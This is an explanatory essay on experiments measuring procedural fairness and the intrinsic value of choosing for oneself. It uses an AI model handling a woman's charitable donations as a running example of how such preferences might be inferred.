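The mother's toss gives the children equal chances but unequal results. Saito (2013), in *Social Preferences under Risk*, models a person who may care about both:

V = δ × U(expected payoffs) + (1 − δ) × expected U(final payoffs)

Here U is Fehr and Schmidt's utility function, in which α is the weight on being behind and β the weight on being ahead. The new weight, δ, lies between zero and one. If δ is one, the person cares only about inequality in what people can expect to get, and if δ is zero, she cares only about inequality in what they end up with.

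Suppose a woman and a stranger toss a fair coin for £10. Each expects £5, so U(expected payoffs) is 5. If she wins, her utility is 10 − 10β, and if she loses, it is −10α. These average 5 − 5(α + β), so the whole toss is worth

V = 5δ + (1 − δ)(5 − 5(α + β)) = 5 − 5(1 − δ)(α + β)

Suppose she is indifferent between the toss and a certain £3 each, so V is 3. This fits δ = 0.5 with α + β = 0.8, where she strongly dislikes unequal results but the equal chances make up for half of that dislike. It also fits δ = 0 with α + β = 0.4, where she gives equal chances no weight and dislikes unequal results half as much. Changing the size of the prize can't distinguish these explanations, because V changes in proportion to the prize under both.

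Saito therefore finds α and β first, from choices that involve no chance. Suppose she is indifferent between getting £10 while the stranger gets £20 and both getting £5. Then 10 − 10α = 5, so α is 0.5. If she is also indifferent between getting £10 while the stranger gets nothing and both getting £7, then 10 − 10β = 7, so β is 0.3. Their sum is 0.8, so δ must be 0.5. If α and β had both been zero, the toss would have been worth £5 to her whatever her δ was, and no choice could have identified δ.

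The calculation assumes that she doesn't mind risk for its own sake. If she does, the toss will be worth less to her, and the analyst will wrongly conclude that she cares little about equal chances. The analyst can check this by offering her a toss that gives £10 to both people or nothing to either. This toss never creates inequality, so the formula values it at £5 each. If she would accept £4 each instead, then part of the gap between £5 and £3 in the original toss probably came from her dislike of risk.

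People sometimes choose to share a chance. In an experiment by Kircher and colleagues that Saito cites, 60 people could take one euro, give it to the Red Cross or let an even lottery decide, and 25% chose the lottery. For people who dislike being behind more than being ahead, Saito's formula implies that sharing the chance equally is best only if δ is at least (1 + α − β)/(α + β). Since δ can't exceed one, β must be at least 0.5. For someone with an α of 0.8 and a β of 0.6, δ must be at least 0.86. Choosing the lottery therefore rules out many combinations of weights but leaves more than one possible.

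To find out whether people care about rules, an experimenter has to compare procedures that lead to the same payoffs with the same chances, such as a coin toss and a decision by a manager who is equally likely to favour either person. Even a precise estimate of δ wouldn't show that someone cares about rules, because Saito's formula gives both procedures the same value. Sugden and Wang point out that equal expected payoffs are a feature of a game's outcomes, not of its rules.

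### Procedures that should make no difference

Chlaß, Güth and Miettinen (2019), in *Purely Procedural Preferences*, designed three such procedures for dividing 200 units of money, worth €6. In each, a proposer chooses between an equal split of 100 each and a generous one that leaves 20 for herself and gives 180 to the responder. The procedures differ in what the responder can do:

- In the ultimatum game, she sees the proposal and then accepts or rejects it.
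- In the yes-no game, she accepts or rejects the proposal without seeing it.
- In the dictator game, she can say whether she agrees, but her answer changes nothing.

If the responder rejects the split in either of the first two games, both people get nothing. Neither possible split gives the proposer more than the responder, so the responder has little reason to reject either one. A self-interested proposer will choose the equal split, and all three games should end with 100 each.

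In the experiment, 352 students each compared the ultimatum game with one of the other two. They made decisions in both roles before learning which role they had. The two procedures were equally likely to be used, but a student could offer 15 cents to guarantee the one she preferred. The offer took effect only if a lottery picked her over her partner. Students also predicted what people in the other role would do.

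Chlaß and colleagues then selected the 140 students who made the same choices in both procedures and expected others to do so too. All the models they reviewed, which cover self-interest, altruism, dislike of inequality, reciprocity, guilt and concern for fair chances, predict that these students will be indifferent between the procedures. Yet 59% stated a preference, and 21% were willing to pay for it.

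The procedures still differ in several ways, and students seem to have cared about different differences. The yes-no game gives each person two options and equal information, while the ultimatum game gives the responder more of both. The yes-no game is also simpler. Proposers who relied more on arguments about equal rights in a separate test of moral judgement were more likely to prefer the yes-no game. Responders' preference for it was related to how much simpler they found it. An analyst who saw only that someone chose the yes-no game couldn't tell which of these differences mattered to her.

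Some of the preference may also come from beliefs that the experiment measured too coarsely. Students said how many of four randomly drawn people would make a given choice, and someone who answers "all four" may be only 80% sure about each. Responders can't reject an offer in the dictator game. If a proposer is only 80% sure that the responder will accept in the ultimatum game, the dictator game is worth 20 units more to her. Paying a fee of 5 units raises the probability of playing the dictator game from one half to one, so she expects to gain 10 units before the fee.

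This could explain why 28 of the 35 proposers in that comparison preferred the dictator game, while only 7 of the 25 responders did. Chlaß and colleagues reply that errors in measured beliefs would not favour the yes-no game, because slightly fewer proposers expected everyone to accept in that game (64 of 93) than in the ultimatum game (66 of 93). This difference is small, so it is weak evidence about any one person's choice.

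Fear of rejection less easily explains why some responders preferred the dictator game, since they knew they would accept the offer. They said they liked a procedure in which nobody could end up with nothing, although this meant giving up a veto they never intended to use.

These results are good evidence that the existing models leave something out. But the part they don't explain includes everything the experiment didn't hold fixed, such as simplicity, small doubts about other people and careless answers. Its size therefore doesn't measure how much people care about fair rules. Asking people to pay removes some of the careless answers, which may be one reason the figure fell from 59% to 21%.

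### Unequal opportunities in a card game

Sugden and Wang looked for evidence of concern about rules in people's anger rather than in their choices between procedures. Two people played a card game in which the higher card won. Under the fair rules, both had the same opportunities to replace their cards, and under the unfair rules, one player had more. The winner got nine lottery tickets and the loser got three. The players could then take tickets from each other in a "vendetta game", where two of every three tickets taken were destroyed.

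People took more after the unfair rules than after the fair ones, although the inequality in tickets was the same. Surprisingly, both the players the unfair rules had helped and those they had harmed took more.

In the University of Jena working paper *Purely Procedural Preferences in Auctions*, Chlaß (2026) argues that this experiment can't isolate a concern for opportunities. If extra replacement cards improve a player's chance of winning, the unfair rules change expected payoffs as well as opportunities. If the cards don't improve that chance, they aren't opportunities by Sugden and Wang's definition, which requires opportunities to lead to different expected outcomes. Sugden and Wang intended the effect on the chance of winning to be too small to notice. But to the extent that players noticed it, someone with Saito's preferences and a positive δ could be angry about her lower chances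 without caring about the rules themselves.

Chlaß also objects that the vendetta game is unequal, because the loser moves first and usually has more options. This makes it hard to interpret the amount people took as a measure of anger. However, the vendetta game was the same after both kinds of card game, so its inequality can't by itself explain why people took more after the unfair one. The objection about expected payoffs seems more serious.

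In an experiment reported in *Essays on Inequality, Fairness and Cooperation* (Jafarzadeh, 2025), participants played a similar card game with equal or unequal opportunities and then decided how much money to redistribute. They redistributed about the same amount in both cases. This doesn't contradict Sugden and Wang, who expected unfair rules to cause resentment more than deliberate correction. But a system that learned only from the redistribution decisions would find almost no sign that the rules mattered.

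In Chlaß's own experiment, 286 students traded as buyers and sellers. The buyer knows the quality of the seller's good, from 0 to 10, and can offer any price in that range. The seller doesn't know the quality and can only accept or reject. If every quality is equally likely and the good is worth 60% as much to the seller as to the buyer, a self-interested seller should accept offers of about 4.29 or more. Buyers won't pay more than a good is worth to them, so an offer of 4.29 means that the quality is at least 4.29. Goods in that range have an average quality of 7.14, so their average value to the seller is 60% of 7.14, or 4.29.

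Buyers who relied more on arguments about equal rights in the moral judgement test tended to offer more than a self-interested seller would require. Chlaß interprets the extra money as compensation for the seller's weaker position. When offers were well below what a self-interested seller would require, sellers who relied on such arguments were more likely to reject them if most goods were of high quality, but more likely to accept them if every quality was equally likely.

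This experiment holds the unequal rules fixed and compares people with different moral views, so it assumes that those views affect offers only through a concern about unequal rights. But buyers who talk about equal rights may be more generous in general, and would then offer more under any rules. Chlaß controls for other kinds of moral argument and for personality, but not for altruism measured in a separate task. A version with equal rights and the same payoffs would be a more direct test, because it should remove compensation for unequal rights but not ordinary generosity.

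### Changing only how she gives

Suppose the woman puts £20 in the food bank's collection box instead of sending it from her phone, and the food bank posts a thank-you card to everyone who uses the box. She may value using the box, or she may only want the card. Like the commuter's two reward functions, these explanations can predict the same behaviour until the link between the step and its result changes. If the food bank starts sending cards to people who give by phone as well, she will still prefer the box only if she values using it.

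We can now test whether she prefers to give in person. Every Friday, she decides to give the food bank £20. She can put the money in the collection box on her way home, or tell the assistant to transfer it at the same moment. The recipient, the amount and the person who decides are the same in both cases. The other differences that might explain her choice have to be matched too:

| Why she might prefer the box | How to remove the difference |
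|---|---|
| She doubts that the transfer will arrive | The food bank confirms both kinds of gift, and she has seen earlier transfers arrive |
| A neighbour sees her give | The box is out of sight, and she uses a sealed envelope |
| She likes the thank-you card | Both kinds of gift bring the same card |
| She enjoys the walk | She walks past the box either way |
| She has always used the box | She tries both methods for several weeks before the test |

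If she still prefers the box, a small charge for using it can show how strongly she prefers it. If a charge of 50p makes her equally likely to use either method, giving in person is worth 50p more to her than a transfer, at least with these differences removed. The 50p may still reflect a difference that nobody thought to remove. For instance, she may value privacy and not want the gift to appear on her bank statement.

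She should also face the same choice with gifts of £5 and £50. If using the box is worth an extra 50p to her each time, the assistant can reasonably use that figure for gifts between £5 and £50. If she doesn't care how she gives £5 but insists on giving £50 by hand, the assistant needs the amount of the gift to estimate how much the method matters to her.

These prices can help show whether she would prefer a transfer to giving nothing when she is in hospital and can't reach the box. Suppose she would have paid a charge of up to £5 to give £20 by hand instead of giving nothing. If giving by hand is worth 50p more to her than a transfer, a transfer is worth £4.50 more to her than no gift. If giving by hand is worth £6 more than a transfer, she would rather give nothing until she comes home. In both cases, she would have used the box every Friday while it was free. The calculation assumes that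 being ill hasn't changed what the gift is worth to her, and that she still gives the instruction herself.

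## Test for a preference for choosing oneself

In the collection box test, the decision to give was the woman's own, whichever method she used. She may also care about who decides. One of the original explanations for her refusal was a wish for choice autonomy, which means deciding for oneself instead of having someone else decide. This wish is hard to measure because people usually get better results when they choose for themselves, so they have a reason to keep control of a decision even if they don't enjoy making it.

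### Two reasons to keep a decision

Suppose the woman's £20 will go either to the food bank or to a museum. The gift is worth 20 to her if it goes to the food bank and 4 if it goes to the museum. She can pick the charity herself or let the assistant pick, and she would give up as much as 8 to pick it herself.

The instrumental benefit of choosing, B, is the value of the option she would pick minus the average value of what she expects the assistant to pick. The intrinsic part, d, is whatever choosing is worth to her apart from that. The most she will pay is B + d, and her payment of 8 fits different combinations, depending on what she expects the assistant to do:

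| How often she expects the assistant to pick the food bank | B | d |
|---|---|---|
| Half the time | 20 − 12 = 8 | 0 |
| Always | 20 − 20 = 0 | 8 |
| A quarter of the time | 20 − 8 = 12 | −4 |

In the last row she would rather not have to choose, but she pays because she thinks the assistant would choose badly.

Freundt, Herz and Kopp (2026) argue in *Choosing (not) to choose* that neither observational data nor surveys can separate the intrinsic value of choosing for oneself from its instrumental value. Making a real decision oneself almost always has some instrumental benefit, and its size depends on what each person wants and what she expects others to do. For example, economists have noticed that many self-employed people and scientists accept lower pay than they could get elsewhere, and have suggested that these people value their independence. But the pay gap also reflects everything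 else the economists did not measure. Surveys have a similar problem, because someone who says it is important to make her own decisions may only mean that she makes better ones.

Even a perfect measure of d would show only how much she values choosing relative to having someone else choose. A d of 8 could mean that she enjoys choosing, that she dislikes having others choose for her, or both. Freundt and colleagues set the intrinsic value of delegating to zero as a normalisation.

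### Making the options equally good

Their solution is to offer people a choice between options they value equally. If the food bank and the museum were worth the same to the woman, B would be zero whatever she expected the assistant to pick, and any amount she paid to choose for herself would equal d.

Freundt and colleagues used lotteries because they could adjust the prizes in small steps. Lottery A paid 600 points with a probability of 25% and 1,600 points with a probability of 75%, which is 1,350 points on average. Lottery B paid 600 or X points with equal probability. Someone who doesn't mind risk is indifferent between the two when X is 2,100, and someone who dislikes risk needs a larger X. Each participant made ten choices between A and B. After most choices, a computer picked the next X to give as much information as possible about where the participant was indifferent and how consistently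 she chose.

The experimenters then offered each participant lottery A and the version of B that seemed equally good to her. In ten more decisions, she could either pay a price to choose the lottery herself or let an anonymous participant choose for her. The anonymous participant received a fixed payment, and so had nothing to gain from either lottery. Some prices were negative, so she received a bonus for choosing the lottery herself. If she delegated whenever the bonus was below 50 points and chose whenever it was above, her d was −50.

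The main sample contained 1,422 people, after the researchers excluded 370 for whom they could not find a point of indifference. Of the 1,422, 53.8% would pay to choose, 27.1% would pay to delegate and 19.1% would pay for neither. The average payment to choose was 67 points, or 5.0% of the expected value of lottery A.

The average combines people with opposite preferences. People who would pay to choose for themselves offered an average of 14% of the expected value, and people who would pay to delegate offered an average of 9%. An assistant that assumed everyone had the average preference would get the direction of the preference wrong for more than a quarter of people.

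The stakes were small. Ten points were worth less than a penny, so the average payment was less than 7p. Freundt and colleagues repeated the experiment in a Swiss laboratory with higher stakes and found an average payment of 43 points, or about 0.22 Swiss francs. The median there was zero, although the differences from the online results were not statistically significant.

They also compared people's payments with their answers to standard questionnaires about how free and in control they felt, and found almost no relationship. This isn't surprising, because someone can feel free without caring much about choosing, or care about choosing because she feels that others control her life.

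### Checking for leftover instrumental benefit

The method depends on the two lotteries being equally good. If the experimenters set X slightly too high or too low, a participant would prefer one lottery and could gain by choosing it herself.

For the median participant, the estimated X was about 25 points away from the values consistent with her choices. Changing X by 25 points changes the expected value of lottery B by 12.5 points, because she wins X only half the time. So if she doesn't mind risk, she loses at most about 12.5 points, even if the other participant always picks the worse lottery. This is much less than the average payment of 67 points. But the median payment was only 12 points, so an error of this size could explain the whole payment of someone who paid that little.

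Freundt and colleagues calculated the leftover benefit more carefully, using each participant's estimated attitude to risk. About half of participants had made highly consistent choices between the lotteries. Their expected leftover benefit was less than 1% of the value of the lotteries, while their average payment to choose was 5.6% of the expected value. The leftover benefit could be substantial for the 4.3% of participants whose choices were highly inconsistent.

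Of the 743 participants who kept the choice and made it, 49.3% picked lottery A and 50.7% picked lottery B. This is limited evidence that they were indifferent, because the split would also be even if half of them strongly preferred A and the other half strongly preferred B. It is more reassuring that people with a higher X were no more likely to pick B. They might have been if the experimenters had often set X too high.

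### Letting a coin decide

In another version of the experiment, 195 people could delegate to a coin toss instead of a person. The average payment to choose fell by about half, to 33 points. 46.7% of people were willing to pay to choose, and 31.3% were willing to pay to delegate. Among the 97 people who had chosen most consistently between the lotteries, the average payment to choose was 15 points, not statistically distinguishable from zero.

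So a large part of what people paid in the main experiment was probably to avoid having another person decide for them. The coin version doesn't show exactly how large that part is, because people knew the coin's odds but not the other participant's. It is also unclear whether someone who hands a decision to a coin has given up her autonomy, since she could see the toss as her own decision to take a gamble.

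### What lotteries leave out

Lotteries make it easy to find a point of indifference, but few people care which of two similar gambles they get. Someone who is happy to let a stranger pick their lottery may insist on choosing their own doctor. Freundt and colleagues acknowledge that the preference may depend heavily on context, so their 5.0% does not estimate the general value of autonomy.

There is also a more basic difficulty. Making the options equally good removes the instrumental benefit, but it may remove the reason some people value choosing, too. Someone may care about making decisions only when they matter, and she would pay nothing in this experiment. (The method also assumes that two options that are equally good when she chooses are equally good when someone else does, and the act of choosing might change that.)

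### Valuing control and delegation out of context

*The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights* (Bartling, Fehr and Herz, 2013) reports an earlier experiment that measured the value of control where decisions had larger consequences. Each pair of participants had a "principal" and an "agent". The principal started with the right to choose between two versions of a project and decide how much effort to put into it, but could hand that right to the agent. Whoever made the decisions paid for the effort, and the project's percentage chance of success equalled the effort chosen.

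The principal chose whether to delegate the decision by setting a minimum effort. If the agent had chosen at least that much effort, he got the decision. Otherwise she kept it. Neither knew the other's choice. Her best minimum was the level of effort at which keeping the decision and handing it over were equally attractive to her. That level doesn't depend on how much effort she expects from the agent, just as the most someone would pay for a product doesn't depend on what she expects it to cost.

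In one of the ten games, failure paid the principal 100 points. Success paid her 220 in her preferred version of the project and 190 in the agent's. Effort E cost 0.01E² points. Suppose she cares only about her own average earnings. If she keeps the decision, she does best with an effort of 60, which costs 36 and gives her an average of

0.6 × 220 + 0.4 × 100 − 36 = 136

If she hands over the decision and the agent puts in an effort of 40, she also gets 0.4 × 190 + 0.6 × 100 = 136, so she should set the minimum effort at 40. If she sets it at 60, she keeps the decision until delegating would earn her 0.6 × 190 + 0.4 × 100 = 154, which means she is giving up 18 points for control.

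Real principals may also care about risk or about the agent's earnings. So in the second part of the experiment, Bartling and colleagues turned each principal's own decisions into pairs of lotteries. The control lottery had the payoffs and probabilities she would face if she kept the decision, and the delegation lottery had those she would face if the agent put in exactly the minimum effort. She saw the lotteries in random order, without knowing where they came from, and stated the smallest certain payment she would accept instead of each.

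If control had no value of its own, each principal should have valued the two lotteries in a pair equally. On average, the 69 principals valued the delegation lotteries 16.7% more than the control lotteries, so they had been turning down better lotteries to stay in control. The average difference was positive for 83% of principals and negative for 16%.

This comparison controls for several beliefs and tastes:

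- Her beliefs about the agent's effort don't matter, because the best minimum is the same whatever she expects.
- Her attitude to risk affects how she values both lotteries, in the delegation game and outside it.
- Her concern for the agent does too, because each lottery also pays another participant what the agent would have received.
- A dislike of unknown odds shouldn't make her keep the decision, because the delegation lottery already assumes the worst that the agent could do after meeting her minimum.

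Bartling and colleagues also tested whether people overvalued control because they thought they could influence luck. Participants could pay to roll the dice that determined their own payoffs, and 91% of principals would pay nothing.

The method doesn't control as well for mistakes. A principal who sets the minimum too high because she misunderstands the game will look as if she values control. The researchers explained the trade-off carefully and let principals revise their decisions, and the minimums varied between games roughly as theory predicts. But the size of the effect is uncertain. When they compared the lotteries by average payoff instead of by the principals' own valuations, the difference was only 7.1%.

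Doubling all the payoffs roughly doubled the value of control in points. This suggests that the value of control could be large for important decisions, and that an assistant shouldn't apply a figure measured on small decisions to them.

### Independence, power or self-reliance

A principal who kept the decision avoided being subject to the agent's choice, but she also gained power over his earnings and got to carry out her own plan. Ferreira, Hanaki and Tarroux (2020), in *On the Roots of the Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, separated these motives by changing who the agent was. They used three versions of the same game with 274 principals in France and Japan:

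- With a human agent, all three motives could matter.
- With a computer program in the agent's place and no other person involved, only the wish to carry out one's own plan could matter, which they call self-reliance.
- With a program deciding on behalf of a human who had no say, power and self-reliance could matter, but independence from another person's decisions could not.

Subtracting the value of control in one version from its value in another gives an estimate for each motive, in points:

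| | Independence | Power | Self-reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| France | −1.1 | 5.9 | 36.5 |
| Japan | −12.1 | −9.5 | 40.9 |

Only the figures for self-reliance are clearly different from zero. This surprised Ferreira and colleagues, who had expected all three motives to be positive.

The estimate for self-reliance is the least secure of the three, though, because it is the effect that remained when the agent was a program. If confusion about the game leads principals to set the minimum effort too high in every version, the error cancels out of the estimates for independence and power, which come from subtracting one version from another, but stays in the estimate for self-reliance. Ferreira and colleagues ran extra versions to check whether principals were avoiding the program's randomness and found no sign of this, but a general tendency to demand too much effort would be harder to exclude.

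Their result also seems to conflict with the coin-toss experiment, in which people paid twice as much to avoid a human decision as to avoid a coin's. The tasks may explain the difference. Ferreira's principals had already made a plan when they found out whether they could use it, and they may have wanted to carry it out whoever the alternative was. People in the lottery experiment had no such plan. Ferreira and colleagues also mention a study by Neri and Rommeswinkel that used a different design and did find a wish for independence. An analyst therefore can't assume that someone who keeps one kind of decision to be free of other people keeps every kind for that reason.

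Freundt and Herz (2025), in *A Cross-Country Study of Preferences for Choice Autonomy*, measured the preference for choosing oneself in large samples of the general population in nine countries, again with the instrumental value of choice removed. They found that the preference was widespread but that its strength differed starkly between countries. Within countries, it was stronger among people who put more weight on self-reliance and personal identity. The differences between countries showed some relation to how people view hierarchy but none to measures of individualism, although nine countries are too few to be confident about either result. A system trained mostly on people from one country could misjudge how much people elsewhere want to decide for themselves.

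### Rival explanations

Someone who pays to choose between two equally good options may have a reason other than autonomy. She may want to keep her options open because she doesn't know what she will want later. The economist David Kreps modelled this preference for flexibility in 1979. In his model, each taste a person might turn out to have picks out a best option on the menu, and the menu's value is the average of what those best options would be worth to her.

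Suppose the woman will give £20 next month to either the food bank or an emergency appeal. Giving to the food bank is worth 20 to her whether or not there is a flood. Giving to the appeal is worth 30 if there is a flood and 10 if there isn't, and she thinks the two equally likely. If she had to commit today, each charity would be worth 20 on average, so she would be indifferent. But if she waits, she can give to the appeal if there is a flood and to the food bank otherwise, which is worth ½ × 30 + ½ × 20 = 25. Keeping the choice is therefore worth 5 to her even if she gets nothing from the act of choosing. As with the ice-cream seller's bets, an observer who saw only what she paid to keep the choice couldn't separate how likely she thinks a flood is from how much the appeal would be worth to her if there were one.

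Freundt and colleagues give a good reply, which is that their participants had no time limit. Anyone undecided could think for as long as she liked before deciding whether to delegate, so she had no need to pay for more time. They also point to the even split between the two lotteries, but uncertain tastes could produce that too. A direct test would vary when the choice takes place. If the woman would pay £1 to choose a charity next month but nothing to choose one today, she wants flexibility.

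Distrust of the delegate should matter little in the lottery experiment, because the delegate could only pick one of two equally good lotteries. People's trust in others was also unrelated to how much they paid. Distrust is harder to rule out outside the laboratory, as with the assistant's transfers.

Some people dislike being responsible for a decision, which lowers d. Bartling and colleagues cite an experiment in which some participants delegated a choice between a fair and an unfair division of money, even when nobody could punish them for it. Someone with a d of −4 might gain 6 from being in control and lose 10 from feeling responsible, but the indifference method measures only the total. An assistant that had both numbers could help this person more, for example by letting them decide while giving them a recommendation they could blame if things went badly.

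People may also like or dislike randomness itself. In some experiments, people pay to have a random device choose between lotteries for them. Someone who likes randomness might pay to delegate because she can't predict what the delegate will do, while someone who dislikes it would pay to choose for herself. Freundt and colleagues say they can't tell from their experiment how much of the behaviour comes from such tastes and how much from autonomy. The coin toss suggests that these tastes aren't the whole explanation, since a dislike of randomness should apply at least as much to a coin as to a delegate.

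An experimenter could remove the randomness by telling each participant beforehand which lottery the delegate would pick. This would have been possible because the delegates had chosen before the main experiment began. If a participant knows she will get lottery A if she delegates, and still pays to choose between A and an equally good B, randomness can't be the reason she pays.

### Choices between menus

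Economists also study the value of choosing by asking people to choose between menus of options. If someone cares only about the result and knows her tastes, a menu is worth as much to her as its best option, so adding a worse option makes no difference. If she pays for the larger menu, she may value flexibility or the act of choosing.

We can separate a preference for choosing from a desire for flexibility by offering a donor an extra option that she would never want, whatever her tastes, such as giving the food bank £19 and throwing £1 away. If she only wants flexibility, she shouldn't pay anything to have that option as well as the £20 gift, but if she enjoys choosing, she might. If she refuses to pay, she may still value choosing but not regard this as a real choice.

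A preference for a smaller menu is also ambiguous. A woman who asks her assistant to hide the option of keeping the £20 may fear temptation, want to avoid guilt or dislike making decisions. When she picks a menu with only the food bank on it over one with both charities, she has chosen the food bank herself. Her choice can therefore show how much she values having options later, but unlike a choice about delegation, it can't show what she would pay to stop someone else deciding.

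Ji (2025), in *A Representation of Preference over Preferences and the Act of Choosing*, offers a formula for what the act of choosing is worth to someone who doesn't care about the result. If she chooses x from menu A, the act is worth

V(x,A) = v(x) − v(r(A))

Here v measures how good each option is according to her ideals, meaning what she thinks a person should prefer. The reference r(A) is the option in the menu that she judges the choice against. If the menu has only one option, that option is its own reference and the value is zero, since she can't show a preference without an alternative.

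Suppose the woman can give £20, £5 or nothing, with ideal values of 10, 4 and 0. If she judges herself against the worst option, these acts are worth 10, 4 and 0 to her. She never does worse than if she had no choice, so she welcomes having one. If she judges herself against the best option, the same acts are worth 0, −6 and −10. She then never does better than if she had no choice, so she would rather not have one if she might fall short.

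In both cases she ranks the three acts in the same order, with the same gaps between them. The term v(r(A)) is the same for every option in a menu, so it cancels when she compares them, just as the shaping term cancelled for actions in the same state. So we couldn't learn whether she was glad to have this menu, however long we watched her choose from it.

To identify which option a person judges her choice against, we need to see how she chooses between sets of options, but those choices could have other explanations. Suppose she always gives £20 a week. If she judges herself against the worst option, she should prefer deciding each week to having a fixed weekly payment. But she would also prefer that if she thought she might need the money one week.

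Ji proposes several ways around this. One is to look for people who remove the best outcome from their own menu, perhaps because it would make a generous choice too easy to be proud of. Ordinary models of menu choice, which emphasise outcomes, don't explain such behaviour. Another is to let someone who will receive money pick the person who divides it, after seeing each candidate's past choices and the alternatives they had. Someone who took $10 when the alternative was nothing showed a preference for money, while someone who took $20 instead of $30 did not. This second method could test Ji's axioms, but it shows how people judge other people's choices, so it is only indirect evidence of what their own choices are worth to them.

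Ji's formula also matters for the indifference method, because it makes choosing worth exactly zero when all the options in a menu are equally ideal. The reference then has the same value as whatever the person picks. The formula therefore can't explain why people pay to choose between two lotteries, unless they think one of them is a more admirable choice. Someone whose preferences fit the formula could also get great satisfaction from choosing generosity over selfishness and still pay nothing in the lottery experiment.

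### Two charities she ranks equally

To apply the indifference method to the woman, the assistant first needs two gifts that she values equally. It can offer her a choice between £20 for the food bank and various amounts for a homeless shelter. Suppose she picks the food bank whenever the shelter would get £22 or less, picks the shelter whenever it would get £26 or more, and wavers in between. The assistant sets the shelter's gift at £24.

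The assistant then asks her who should choose between the two gifts. She can pay a small charge from her own spending money to make the choice herself, or let the assistant choose for free. The assistant makes the transfer in both cases, and the charity confirms it, so she isn't paying to give in person. She has to decide today, which leaves little time for her tastes to change. The assistant tells her beforehand which charity it would choose, so she isn't paying to avoid uncertainty.

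Suppose she will pay up to £1 to pick for herself. She may not be exactly indifferent between the gifts, but the shelter's £24 is within £2 of the amount that would make her indifferent. If she would pay at most 30p of her own money to add £2 to the shelter's gift, then picking the better gift is worth at most 30p to her. Her d is therefore between 70p and £1, which is precise enough for most purposes.

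She may also waver between £22 and £26 because she finds the charities hard to compare. If she is indifferent at £24, an extra £5 for the shelter should make her prefer it. If it doesn't, she hasn't made up her mind, and she may be paying for the chance to think more.

The figure applies to deciding which charity gets the money. When she refused the assistant's original offer, she may have cared more about deciding whether to give. The assistant can test this in the same way, by finding the size of gift at which she is indifferent between giving and keeping the money. If that is £35, it can ask what she would pay to decide for herself whether to give it. She might pay £3 for this and only £1 to pick the charity. The assistant could then reasonably suggest where her money goes, but should let her decide whether to give.

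While she is in hospital, the assistant can easily respect this preference by messaging her to ask. If she is too ill to answer, the assistant has to either send the money or hold on to it. Her d is then little help in deciding between these, because she doesn't get to choose in either case. She may still mind more if the assistant spends her money without asking than if it does nothing, and a test that only compares choosing with delegating wouldn't show that.

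## Check whether the act of choosing changes the value of the options

In the tests so far, an observer infers what the woman values from what she chooses or pays. While she is in hospital, though, the assistant may decide for her, and being given an outcome can feel different from choosing it. The observer can't compare the two experiences by asking her to choose between them, because making that choice may itself bring guilt, pride or anxiety.

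### The cost of being asked

Suppose a woman has £10, and keeping it is worth 10 to her if nobody asks her to give. If a collector asks, refusing makes her feel guilty, so keeping everything is worth only 4, while giving £5 is worth 5. She therefore gives £5, and being asked leaves her worse off by 10 − 5 = 5.

An observer who saw only the gift might think she was glad to have the chance to give. To check, he could let her pay to avoid the collector. But avoiding the collector may also make her feel guilty. If this guilt is as bad for her as losing k and she pays a fee of p, she ends up with the equivalent of 10 − k − p. If that is more than 5, she prefers it to being asked, so she pays at most 5 − k.

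If she will pay at most £3 to avoid the collector, the observer will conclude that being asked is as bad for her as losing £3. But if avoiding the collector makes her feel guilt as bad as losing £k, being asked is as bad as losing £(3 + k). That is £5 if k is 2 and £9 if k is 6. She would pay at most £3 in each case, so the observer can't infer k from her choices.

### Preferences that no choice can reveal

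Kőszegi and Rabin (2008) show in *Choices, situations, and happiness* that this problem is general. Let W(X) be any number that depends only on the menu X. If we add it to the value of every option in X, it cancels like the reference term in Ji's formula, so her choices can't show which menu leaves her better off.

In Kőszegi and Rabin's most extreme example, a person would be happiest if a painful early death were her only option, but would choose cake over death whenever she could. None of her choices would reveal this. They say that we can use common sense to rule out this possibility, but then our conclusion depends on common sense as well as on her choices.

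In a more realistic case, someone might choose $11 for herself and $25 for a stranger over $10 each. She may still envy the stranger enough to be happier if somebody else gave them both $10, but be unwilling to hurt the stranger by choosing that herself. If so, an α estimated from her choices understates how much being behind bothers her, because it measures how far she acts on that dislike.

Some effects of menus show up in choices. *Maximization and the Act of Choice* (Sen, 1997) argues that who chooses can matter, as it did to the guest at the garden party, and so can the menu. A polite guest leaves the last apple in a bowl but takes one if there are two. Adding the second apple changes how she ranks taking the first one and taking nothing, so an observer can see that the menu matters. The effects that worry Kőszegi and Rabin are harder to detect because they don't change the order of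 the options within each menu.

Sen adds that people sometimes have to choose before they have made up their minds. In that case, choosing x doesn't even show that they judged x to be at least as good as the alternatives.

### Why choices between menus don't solve the problem

Bernheim, Kim and Taubinsky (2024), in *Welfare and the Act of Choosing*, call this the Non-Comparability Problem. They adapt an example from Kőszegi and Rabin about Norma, who has to divide some money with a friend. She would love someone else to give her all of it, but she can't bear to be responsible for leaving her friend with nothing, so she splits it equally. If we let her hand the decision to someone who will certainly give her everything, she will still feel responsible, so she will keep the decision and split the money.

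Bernheim and colleagues use a simple model for such cases, in which a person gets the ordinary value of an outcome minus a penalty for falling short of the most virtuous option she had. The table applies this model to two women with £10 each. The first loses 6 units of value through guilt if she keeps everything when she could have given £5. The second feels no guilt and likes giving.

| What happens | Value to the reluctant giver | Value to the willing giver |
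|---|---|---|
| Nobody asks, and she keeps £10 | 10 | 10 |
| Someone else gives £5 of her money without asking | 5 | 11 |
| A collector asks, and she keeps £10 | 4 | 10 |
| A collector asks, and she gives £5 | 5 | 11 |

Both women give when asked, and each would need more than £1 in compensation to refuse. If the reluctant giver feels as guilty about avoiding the collector as about refusing him, each would also need more than £1 to avoid him. An assistant that copied their choices would give £5 for each of them without asking, leaving the willing giver better off by the equivalent of £1 and the reluctant giver worse off by £5.

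The guilt may fade when a choice is further from the outcome, as when someone picks a restaurant before picking a dish. Bernheim and colleagues allow for feelings at every stage of a decision and prove that all the choices are then consistent with any values for the final outcomes. An analyst can identify the values by assuming that the earliest stage causes no feelings, but can't test that assumption with choices from those stages. If the analyst adds an even earlier stage, they have to make the same assumption about that one.

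### Combining choices with ratings of feelings

We could instead ask people how happy they are, since their answers can reflect both the outcome and the experience of choosing it, but a single rating combines several feelings with weights that depend on the question. Suppose Norman's only feelings are hunger, which he would rate at 3, and tiredness, which he would rate at 6, where higher numbers are better. He might rate his happiness at 4, which gives hunger twice as much weight as tiredness, and his satisfaction at 5, which gives tiredness twice as much weight as hunger. We can't tell from these ratings which weights match what he wants.

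Bernheim and colleagues ask people to rate several feelings for each option, then use their choices to estimate how much each feeling matters to them. With these weights, they can estimate the value of situations that people didn't choose.

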